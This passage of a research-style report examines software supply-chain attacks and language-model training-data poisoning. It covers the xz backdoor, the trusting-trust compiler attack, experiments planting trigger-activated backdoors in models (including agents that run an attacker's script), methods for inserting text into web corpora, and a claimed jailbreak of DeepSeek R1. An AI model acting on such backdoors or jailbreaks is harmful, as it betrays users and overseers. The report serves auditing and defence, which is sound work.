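Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script at once, but the script might not have looked suspicious. Release archives often contain files that the repository lacks, such as manual pages and generated configuration scripts, which let distributors compile the program with fewer tools. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the xz archives contained many legitimate scripts of this kind. Malka considered an automatic check for such differences in NixOS but decided it wouldn't work in practice, because harmless differences are too common.

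Malka suggests that distributors instead compile the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then compare the outputs. Manual pages and generated scripts shouldn't affect the finished library, so any remaining difference needs explaining. When Malka tried this on the backdoored xz, the two libraries were identical, because NixOS doesn't build Debian or RPM packages and the backdoor had never become active there. Malka then repeated the test with the variable that marks an RPM build set. The library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository 210, and the larger one contained a function known to belong to the backdoor.

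Malka admits the article's title is "a little bit catchy", since the test would have found nothing on NixOS as it stood. The test should have detected the backdoor in Debian's build environment, where it was active, but nobody was running the test there.

Both kinds of comparison work only if the attacker kept part of the attack out of the repository. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's own account, confirms that the trigger code never entered the repository and that the test files were harmless without it. But Jia Tan had permission to add it. If Jia Tan had done so, the archive, the repository and the binary would all have matched, and somebody would have had to find the attack by reading the script or noticing its effects. Jia Tan presumably kept the script out because more people look at the repository than at the archive. The comparison is useful because it forces an attacker to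 put everything where reviewers might see it.

### What distributors changed

Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on 28 March, the day before the public disclosure. The April report from Reproducible Builds (2024) describes further responses. A developer known as kpcyrd released backseat-signed, a tool that checks whether a repository snapshot is the declared source of a package in Debian or Arch Linux. kpcyrd argued that distributors who claim to build from source should use such snapshots instead of archives "with 25k lines of pre-generated shell-script". The maintainer of libntlm, a small library, began publishing archives without generated files. PostgreSQL, a database project, keeps the generated files but makes the archive reproducible, so anyone can check it against the repository.

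NixOS couldn't simply switch xz to the repository version, because compiling that version requires a tool called Autoconf, and building Autoconf requires xz. The ready-made scripts in the archive avoid this circular dependency. Malka's second build from the repository would have to wait until the tools exist.

The most far-reaching change came on 10 May 2026, when Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's "testing" branch, which becomes its next release, no longer accepts new packages that can't be reproduced or existing packages that stop being reproducible. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reported that about 98% of the processor-independent packages in that branch already passed. The rule would probably not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Debian had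 imported the release archive as its source and a rebuild would have started from the bad script.

Rebuilders can also unintentionally start from different source. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2026) examined 28 widely used Java packages whose developers' published source didn't match the source Google or Oracle used for an independent rebuild. The main cause was code generated during the build. For three packages, the two builds had apparently used different versions from the repository. Dietrich and Hassanshahi also built another package ten times, and its generated code varied from one build to the next. An auditor has to rule out causes like these before treating a mismatch as evidence of an attack.

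### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Source code that everybody has read can still produce a harmful binary. Ken Thompson made the argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile it with an earlier version of itself. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler does two extra things:

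1. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these extra behaviours to the result.

The attacker compiles the altered source once and then restores the original, leaving clean source and a compromised compiler binary. Anyone who uses that binary to compile the clean source gets another compromised compiler, and the same happens with every later version. Independent rebuilds don't expose the problem if all the builders start from the same compromised compiler, because they all produce the same compromised binary.

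A cruder attack of this type happened in 2015, when somebody put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, on a Chinese file-sharing service. iPhone developers who used them unknowingly built malware into their apps. Reproducible Builds points out that recompiling those apps with a clean compiler would have exposed the problem. It is harder to know that a compiler is clean if it could have inherited a fault from an earlier compiler.

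David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation sets out a test called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, T, preferably with a different history from the suspect compiler, A. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Compile A's source with A, and separately with T. The two resulting compilers usually differ in their bits, because A and T translate code differently. But if A and T are honest, the new compilers behave identically, since both are translations of the same source.
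2. Use each of the new compilers to compile A's source again. Two compilers that behave identically should now produce identical bits.

If A contains Thompson's backdoor, only one of the two final binaries will contain it, so they will differ. The test compares two versions of A, so T can be slow or old-fashioned. The test assumes that T doesn't contain a matching backdoor and that compilation is deterministic, which is why Wheeler's method needs reproducible builds. A match shows that A's binary corresponds to A's source. If the source itself contains a backdoor, both binaries will contain it and the test will pass.

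RepOps, Gensyn's closed arithmetic library, has the same role in Open-1B's training as a compiler has in a software build. RepOps doesn't compile itself, so testing it against a second, independently written library would take only one round.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Bootstrappable builds deal with Thompson's problem by removing as many unexplained binaries as possible from the start of the build chain. Building an operating system normally begins with ready-made compilers and tools. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, once needed about 250 megabytes of them. Its developers cut this to 145 megabytes, which Cascadian notes is still too much to audit.

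Guix now starts from a 357-byte program that does little more than turn typed hexadecimal digits into machine code, and is short enough for a person to check by hand. Builders use it to make a slightly more capable tool, use that to make another, and continue through a simple C compiler and old versions of GCC, the standard open-source compiler, to a modern GCC. The chain still needs hardware and normally an operating system, though some developers are working on versions that start without one.

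Cascadian ends, under the heading "Forget Trust, Verify", by listing what users need: open-source software, reproducible builds, bootstrapping, diverse compilation and a lot of computing time. This is too optimistic, because these can show that a binary came from its source, but somebody still has to understand what the source does. xz was open source and reproducible, and the attacker was one of its developers.

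### How far the comparison carries to models

The comparison works well for claim 1 if the corpus and training code count as a model's source code and the weights as its binary. Fully replaying Open-1B's training would give the same kind of assurance as independently rebuilding a Debian package, and would miss the same kind of attack.

It works less well for claim 3, that nobody planted anything harmful in the inputs. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and a reviewer can work out line by line what a change does. Nobody reads all of Debian's roughly 380 million lines of code, but the work is divided among some 37,000 packages, and a new version usually changes only part of a package. Open-1B is a small model, but its corpus has roughly 450 billion tokens. If a line of code is about ten tokens, that is more than a hundred times as much text as Debian, and most of it wasn't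 written with a reviewer in mind.

A reader also can't tell what a document will do to the model, because training adjusts many weights a little in response to each page, and the effect depends on the other pages. Training documents are more like the xz test files than like source code. The test files were data, they had a plausible reason to be there, and a reviewer learned little by looking at them. But they did nothing until a build script read them, and a build script that unpacks a test file and runs the contents is plainly suspicious once somebody looks. Training code is supposed to read every document, so an attacker who poisons the corpus doesn't need an extra script, and reviewing the code won't reveal the attack.

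Malka's test of outputs doesn't transfer to models. It works for software because adding a manual page leaves the compiled library unchanged. Adding a harmless page to a training corpus, however, changes the weights. Comparing the inputs directly is more promising. Without training anything, an auditor could download the four public datasets behind Open-1B's corpus, apply Gensyn's filters and check whether the result matches the published corpus. This would expose pages Gensyn had added, but not pages already in the datasets. As with the Java packages, the auditor would first have to make sure they were using the same versions.

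The slowdown that led Freund to the xz backdoor has no obvious equivalent in a language model either. A model of a given design does essentially the same arithmetic for each token whatever the values of its weights, so a backdoor needn't make it slower or its file larger. A backdoored model is also harder to repair. Debian went back to an older version of xz within a day of learning about the backdoor, but deleting a poisoned page from a corpus doesn't change weights already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint, which could mean repeating most of the run.

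Models are easier to audit in other respects. The xz script checked its environment and stayed inactive in many places where an investigator might have tested it. Text in a training corpus isn't executed, so it can't behave differently for an auditor. If the auditor replays the training exactly, their copy of the model learns any backdoor that the published model learned, and they can experiment on that copy.

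A model can also start without an unexplained binary. Open-1B's starting weights come from a seed even simpler than Guix's 357 bytes. But the quality-scoring models that helped select its corpus are unexplained inputs unless somebody can reproduce them too. Synthetic data from a teacher model whose training is private raises the same problem more directly, as a later section on Marin Snowball and OLMo 3 explains.

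The record of a fully open model is also unusually complete. A software repository preserves every change in order, but the xz script was never in the repository. After the disclosure, GitHub disabled the project's repositories until 9 April, and the bad archives disappeared from both GitHub and the project's website. Malka found a copy in NixOS's cache. After a complete replay of a model's training, investigators who learn of an attack years later can search the published corpus and know that it holds everything the model was trained on during the run, though the search is useful only once somebody knows what the harmful documents look like. Debian's developers have taken up the question of how much of this record a distributor should demand in their debate on AI models.

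## The 250-document experiments: poison in public pretraining text

The xz attacker worked for more than two years to get a backdoor into one project. Someone who wants to poison a language model's corpus may only have to publish web pages, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web. The danger depends partly on how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 were enough in their experiments, even when the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which in Open-1B's corpus would be about 332,000 documents of average length.

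*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls planting poison in training text data poisoning, and distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure. Rerunning the training can expose secret changes to the procedure, but if the poison is in the published corpus, the rerun will produce the same weights as the original.

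### Training 72 models on poisoned text

Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power and that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal. Larger models therefore read more clean text, and the same 250 documents made up a smaller share of it:

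| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents with three different seeds, for a total of 72 models.

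The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to continue with gibberish when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, and to write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't have done that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model without safety training tends to continue harmful text anyway.

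Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

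With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest with 500 documents.

### Why the count matters more than the share

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poison in the larger corpora used in these runs. The runs with half and twice as much text help to separate the two effects because they change the amount of clean data but not the model's size. The results stayed similar, though these runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data.

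Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway checkpoint and added text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. At every share, the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far.

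They found the same in fine-tuning, where they could vary the amount of clean data much more widely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Their fitted formula implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and about 34 in the larger one. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they rise.

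When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total for the attack to succeed. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, however much of it each step contains. If so, an attacker who secretly put a few hundred poisoned documents into a single step of Open-1B's training, a possibility raised earlier, would probably achieve less than one who spread them out. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, the attack reached a high success rate after four batches, or about 4,000 samples.

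### Does the backdoor last?

Post-training could weaken or remove a backdoor before a model reaches its users. Souly and colleagues say they did not show an attack surviving realistic post-training, and their smaller tests gave mixed results.

Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly. In one test, five batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000 training batches were poisoned, and the rest of the run used clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and did not reach zero.

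Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked much better. It brought the backdoor's success rate in Pythia close to zero, and about 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. But this test favours the defender, because the new examples taught the model to avoid exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. Developers train their models to refuse common kinds of harmful request, so the method might work against a backdoor that makes a model comply with those requests. They can't choose their examples so well if they don't know what a backdoor does.

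### Later experiments on harder behaviours

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Two months later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published a direct test of a more dangerous behaviour. Two of them, Carlini and Rando, had also worked on the 250-document experiments.

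Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's script. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, then put the agents through three stages of clean post-training, including reinforcement learning.

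At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, and in about half of all attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack worked on only 10.5% of requests. On a standard set of 300 requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command after post-training. They also did about as well as clean agents on tests of general ability.

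With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five configurations that Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. They found no steady threshold at higher counts either. After post-training, 50,000 documents with the rare trigger gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between seeds, so these figures don't establish a trend. But 250 is evidently not a general threshold for harmful behaviour.

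Two groups tested whether the success of poisoning in fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, and they reached opposite results. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent, in which whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number, not the share. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so the result supports the claim that the number matters but not the figure of 250. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that made a model bring up Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which suggests that the share mattered instead. The results may differ because clean examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to weaken it, whereas every clean answer that omits Catholicism counteracts a general habit of mentioning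 it.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor grew stronger with model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival and found that larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two groups planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, so both findings may be right. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

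### How an outsider gets text into a corpus

Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to get it there from outside. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to guarantee that it gets in, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

The first attack exploits the fact that many datasets are lists of web addresses. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, their makers publish only the list, and each developer downloads the pages. The maker may have checked a page when compiling the list, but the page may have changed by the time a developer downloads it. An attacker can also buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images with captions, at roughly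 $60.

The second depends on timing. Some datasets include copies of sites such as Wikipedia, made on a schedule that outsiders can predict. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in the dataset even if a volunteer removes it from the live site a few minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues suggested a defence for each. A dataset's maker can publish a hash of every item, so that a developer can reject any item that has changed since. The team added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. Sites can make their copies in random order, or hold back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

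An exact rerun needs the original text, so a developer who wants outsiders to audit a model can't publish only a list of web addresses. Because Gensyn published the corpus itself, later changes to those pages can't affect a replay of Open-1B's training. But the published copy also preserves any poison that was on a page when the page was first collected.

Graf and colleagues studied a cruder method that needs no expired domains or careful timing: posting comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

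- 3.4% of a sample of about 180,000 crawled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the language and quality filters that developers of open models use.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting. Their estimate may overstate the attacker's chances, though, because they didn't test whether moderators or spam filters would have removed the text. To avoid harming real sites, they used saved copies of pages and replaced existing comments with their own text.

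Filtering and other processing also affect some kinds of poison more than others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The gibberish poison used in the best-known experiment may therefore be among the easiest to keep out of a corpus.

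### The claim about DeepSeek R1

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator announced one in *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025). Pliny, who uses a pseudonym, is known for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and keeps a collection of them for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub.

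By their account, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny's online name and told the model to "liberate" itself made DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, drop its restrictions. The prompt worked without internet access. They concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the GitHub collection and that the model had learned to break its own rules. They add that someone in an online discussion had predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

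This evidence is weak. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator had no access to R1's training data and cite no confirmation from DeepSeek. Under "Confirmation", they refer to Figueroa's own post on X. They don't report how often the prompt worked, or whether it also worked with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether R1 had learned something from the collection or would have complied with a similar prompt about anyone. R1's training data may also have included news and discussion about Pliny, which could have led it to go along with the prompt.

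Because the prompt worked offline, the model could not have looked up Pliny's instructions on the web while answering. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny claimed a similar success against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max at about the same time. By Pliny's account, that model used its search tool while answering to find instructions Pliny had put online months before, so its training data needn't have contained them.

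R1's corpus plausibly included the GitHub collection, since developers gather a great deal of public code and text from that site. The account does not establish whether the collection changed R1's behaviour. Even so, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in the policy report *AI Integrity* that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing only the original post.

If DeepSeek had published R1's corpus and made its training replayable, a sceptic could have settled the matter. They could have searched the corpus for the collection, and if it was there, somebody with enough computing power could have retrained the model without it and tried the prompt again.

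### Searching 332 million documents

An auditor can easily search a corpus for a known text, but finding poison is much harder without knowing what it looks like. If 250 of the 332.2 million documents in Open-1B's corpus were poisoned, the auditor would be looking for about one document in 1.3 million.

This is only an illustration, and nothing suggests that the corpus contains such documents. Souly and colleagues trained their models on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while Open-1B was trained on about 250 tokens per parameter, so nobody knows whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in it. The run also used only 89% of the corpus, so on average about 222 of the 250 documents would have been used in training. That is between the 100 that failed in the experiments and the 250 that succeeded.

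If an auditor reads n documents chosen at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is approximately

1 − (1 − 250 / 332,200,000)^n

A reader would have to check about 0.92 million documents for an even chance of encountering a poisoned one, and about 4 million for a 95% chance. At 30 seconds per document and eight hours a day, that would take about 960 working days for the even chance and more than 4,000 for the 95% chance. The reader would also have to recognise the poison, which isn't always possible, because some training data carries hidden traits but looks harmless, as a later section describes.

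An auditor who finds one poisoned document would still have to find many more to remove the threat. A random sample of 4 million documents would contain about three of the 250 on average. To get the number down to 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the auditor would have to find and delete 150, which would mean reading about 200 million documents at random. The first discovery would help a lot if the other poisoned documents shared a phrase the auditor could search for. That is less likely if the trigger is as ordinary as a file path, or if the poison consists of varied and plausible technical prose, as the most effective kind did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

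An automatic detector can scan every document, but if it wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, it will flag about 332,000 of them. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged documents would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one clean document in 1.3 million.

False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor than for a developer. Before training, a developer can delete everything the detector flags and lose only 0.1% of the corpus, without working out which documents were poisoned. An auditor examining a finished model would have to investigate the flagged documents or pay for another training run. For the developer, the poisoned documents that the detector misses matter more than false alarms. Hu and colleagues argue that filters have to catch nearly all the poison because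 an attacker needs so little. Against exactly 250 poisoned documents, a detector that caught 60% might be enough, since it would leave 100, but an attacker who expected a filter could plant more.

Testing the model's general performance wouldn't help much to detect poison. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones after pretraining. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied how poison lowers a model's overall quality, which required more poison than backdoors do.

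### What exact replay does with poisoned text

Donaghy and colleagues cite the 250-document result as a reason for making Open-1B exactly replayable, since looser checks could miss a backdoor that takes so few documents to plant. This is a good argument if the developer left the poisoned documents out of the published corpus.

If the 250 poisoned documents are in the published corpus, an auditor who replays a training step that contains one of them will get the published hash. A complete audit would reproduce the backdoor and confirm that it came from the declared inputs.

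Knowing the origin of the weights has some value once someone discovers a backdoor. If the whole run has passed an audit and the code is clean, investigators can focus on the corpus and test a suspicion by retraining without the suspect documents.

If the poison were spread evenly through the run, the first poisoned document would appear after about 570 steps on average, so investigators running that test would have to repeat more than 99% of the training. They would also have to find the poisoned documents first, and a matching hash does not show where they are.

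## LAION-5B: what inspection of a published dataset found, and when

Outsiders can find harmful material in a published dataset, but only if they search for it. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.8 billion captioned images that developers used to train popular image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harms from technology, reported that the dataset linked to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse.

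LAION had built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its software collected the link and caption of each image and discarded those whose caption didn't match the image. LAION published only the links, the captions and some computed scores, including an estimate of how likely each image was to be sexually explicit. Developers downloaded the images themselves. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, counted 1,331 citations of the paper that announced LAION-5B, and names Midjourney and Stable Diffusion among the models trained partly on the dataset. LAION, however, had advised against using the dataset for finished products.

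### Early warnings

According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, public chat messages show that LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that abuse images might get into their datasets. LAION tried to filter them out with keywords and an image classifier. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said that LAION could have excluded all the known images if it had consulted a child safety organisation.

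People who worked with the dataset had also mentioned seeing suspicious entries, but nobody had measured the problem. Thiel partly attributed this to the law, which forbids people to search for such images and requires them to report any they find. Stanford started work in about September 2023, after an outsider who had been unable to get anyone to act brought it a sample of links. None of the links matched a known abuse image, but the request led Thiel to look for a better method.

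### How Stanford searched the dataset

An ordinary cryptographic hash finds only exact copies of a file. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters an image. Thiel combined both kinds with other methods:

1. Thiel selected the entries most likely to be illegal, using their captions and LAION's own scores, and sent the links to PhotoDNA. The service fetched each image and compared it with a database of known abuse images.
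2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, checked the matches and weeded out false alarms.
3. Thiel used the confirmed matches to find images with similar content, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, looked for abuse images that weren't yet in any database. The Canadian centre checked those it scored highest.
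5. Thiel compared exact hashes in the dataset with a list of known images from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The researchers never viewed the images themselves, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports that the confirmed material included new images as well as known ones. The search covered more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset, and about 30% of the links the researchers tried no longer worked. They called the result "a significant undercount" (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023). Thiel guessed that the true number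 was two to five times the number found.

PhotoDNA's default limit was about five images a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. Choosing likely entries first made the search practical.

### The cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report (LAION, 2023). LAION had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, and later complained that Stanford should have told it before telling the press.

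On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries. Child protection organisations had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel had supplied more. LAION had computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 as a precaution, after Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could poison such a dataset by changing the images behind its links. It compared these with the supplied hashes and removed the 2,236 matches it found, without opening any suspect images.

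LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. But that figure doesn't refute Thiel's higher estimate, because the exact hashes would have missed resized copies of known images, and no list contains images that nobody has reported.

Removing only the matching links would also have been dangerous, because anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one to get a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries as well, which hid the illegal links among mostly harmless ones. People who still had the old dataset could safely use the same comparison to clean their copies.

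### Models already trained on the images

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel recommended withdrawing models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards, and Fortune (2023) reported a call for download sites to stop offering them. At the end of December 2023, Thiel thought there were probably thousands of these models and knew of no site that had removed any. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that Runway, a company involved in developing Stable Diffusion, had recently removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. The removal came more than eight months after Thiel's report and did not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

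No one established how much the images had affected the models, either. Thiel wrote that the images probably had some influence, but not necessarily a drastic one, since a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity. Retraining Stable Diffusion without the images might have answered the question, but so many links were dead that no one could have repeated the original training exactly from the published dataset.

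### What publication made possible

LAION-5B was public for more than a year before anyone reported a systematic search for abuse images, even though hundreds of research projects had used it. Stanford's search took about three months. The publication of a model's corpus is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked it. Someone deciding whether to use the model would learn more from knowing who searched the corpus, what they were looking for and how much of it they covered.

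But Stanford could search the dataset only because LAION had published it. Thiel made this point to Hendrix and suspected that developers of closed models had similar problems, which outsiders couldn't investigate. He also noted that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion had already come out with less information about their training, which made them harder to check than version 1.5.

The method is less useful against poisoning. LAION's 2,236 matches amount to about one entry in 2.6 million, which is rarer than 250 poisoned documents would be in Open-1B's corpus. A random sample of 32 million entries would have contained only about a dozen of them. Stanford found far more because it had databases of known images and could use LAION's own scores to decide where to look. An attacker can write new poison that is on no list and looks like ordinary text. Searching for similar items, as Thiel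 did in the third step, might also find poison, but only after someone has found a first example.

### Searching trillions of words

Searching a text corpus for a known phrase is now fast and fairly cheap. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine for this purpose using a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the text "to be or not to be", the list would run:

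1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Every occurrence of a phrase is the start of one of these entries, and those entries are next to each other in the list. "To be" occurs twice, in entries 5 and 6. A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 40 steps for a trillion words.

Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. At the same speed, an index of Open-1B's corpus would take about 15 hours to build. It would occupy about 3 terabytes, at seven bytes per token.

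Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed index that is 44% the size of the text but slower to search. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine, and estimated that all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Their public search page covers DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that supplied two-thirds of Open-1B's corpus. Gensyn used only part of DCLM-Baseline, so an investigator who found a suspect phrase there would still have to check whether the web page containing it was in Gensyn's corpus.

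Xu and colleagues used the index to look for questions from 24 standard AI tests. They found a substantial number of questions from 12 of the tests, including up to 40% of one reading test. As in the search for abuse images, the researchers already had the material they were looking for.

OLMoTrace, described by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), instead starts from a response written by one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It finds the longest passages in the response that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, including those used in post-training. If that model issued a suspicious command, an investigator could check within seconds whether the same command appeared in its training data. But the investigator would first have to get the model to issue the command,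 which may require knowing the trigger.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the response, and the OLMoTrace team warns against reading it that way. GPT-4o, which the team used to judge the results, rated the first document shown as relevant in 63.3% of cases. Small changes to the wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on program code with renamed variables. It found that, for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

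*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) describes a system meant to overcome this dependence on exact wording. It uses a language model to suggest synonyms and related terms, searches for combinations of them with infini-gram, and ranks the results by meaning. On a standard test collection, searching for the key terms alone could reach 69.6% of the relevant documents on average, and adding the suggested terms raised this to 85%. But those searches returned about 3.8 million documents per question, of which about 228 were relevant. After the full system narrowed the results to 1,000 documents, only 39% of the relevant ones remained. An auditor could use the system to find examples of a suspected theme, but not to show that a corpus contained none.

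| Tool | What the user supplies | Text searched | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | A phrase | 1.4 trillion tokens | Under 0.02 seconds to count matches |
| Infini-gram mini | A phrase | 17 terabytes (DCLM-Baseline) | Under 0.4 seconds for up to 10 characters, 25 seconds for 1,000 |
| OLMoTrace | A model's response | 4.6 trillion tokens | 4.5 seconds |
| InfiniSearch | A question or claim | 33 billion tokens | 33 seconds before ranking |

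Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out that few fully open models have an index like these. Publishing one with the corpus would save each outside investigator from building their own.

### Filtering a whole corpus

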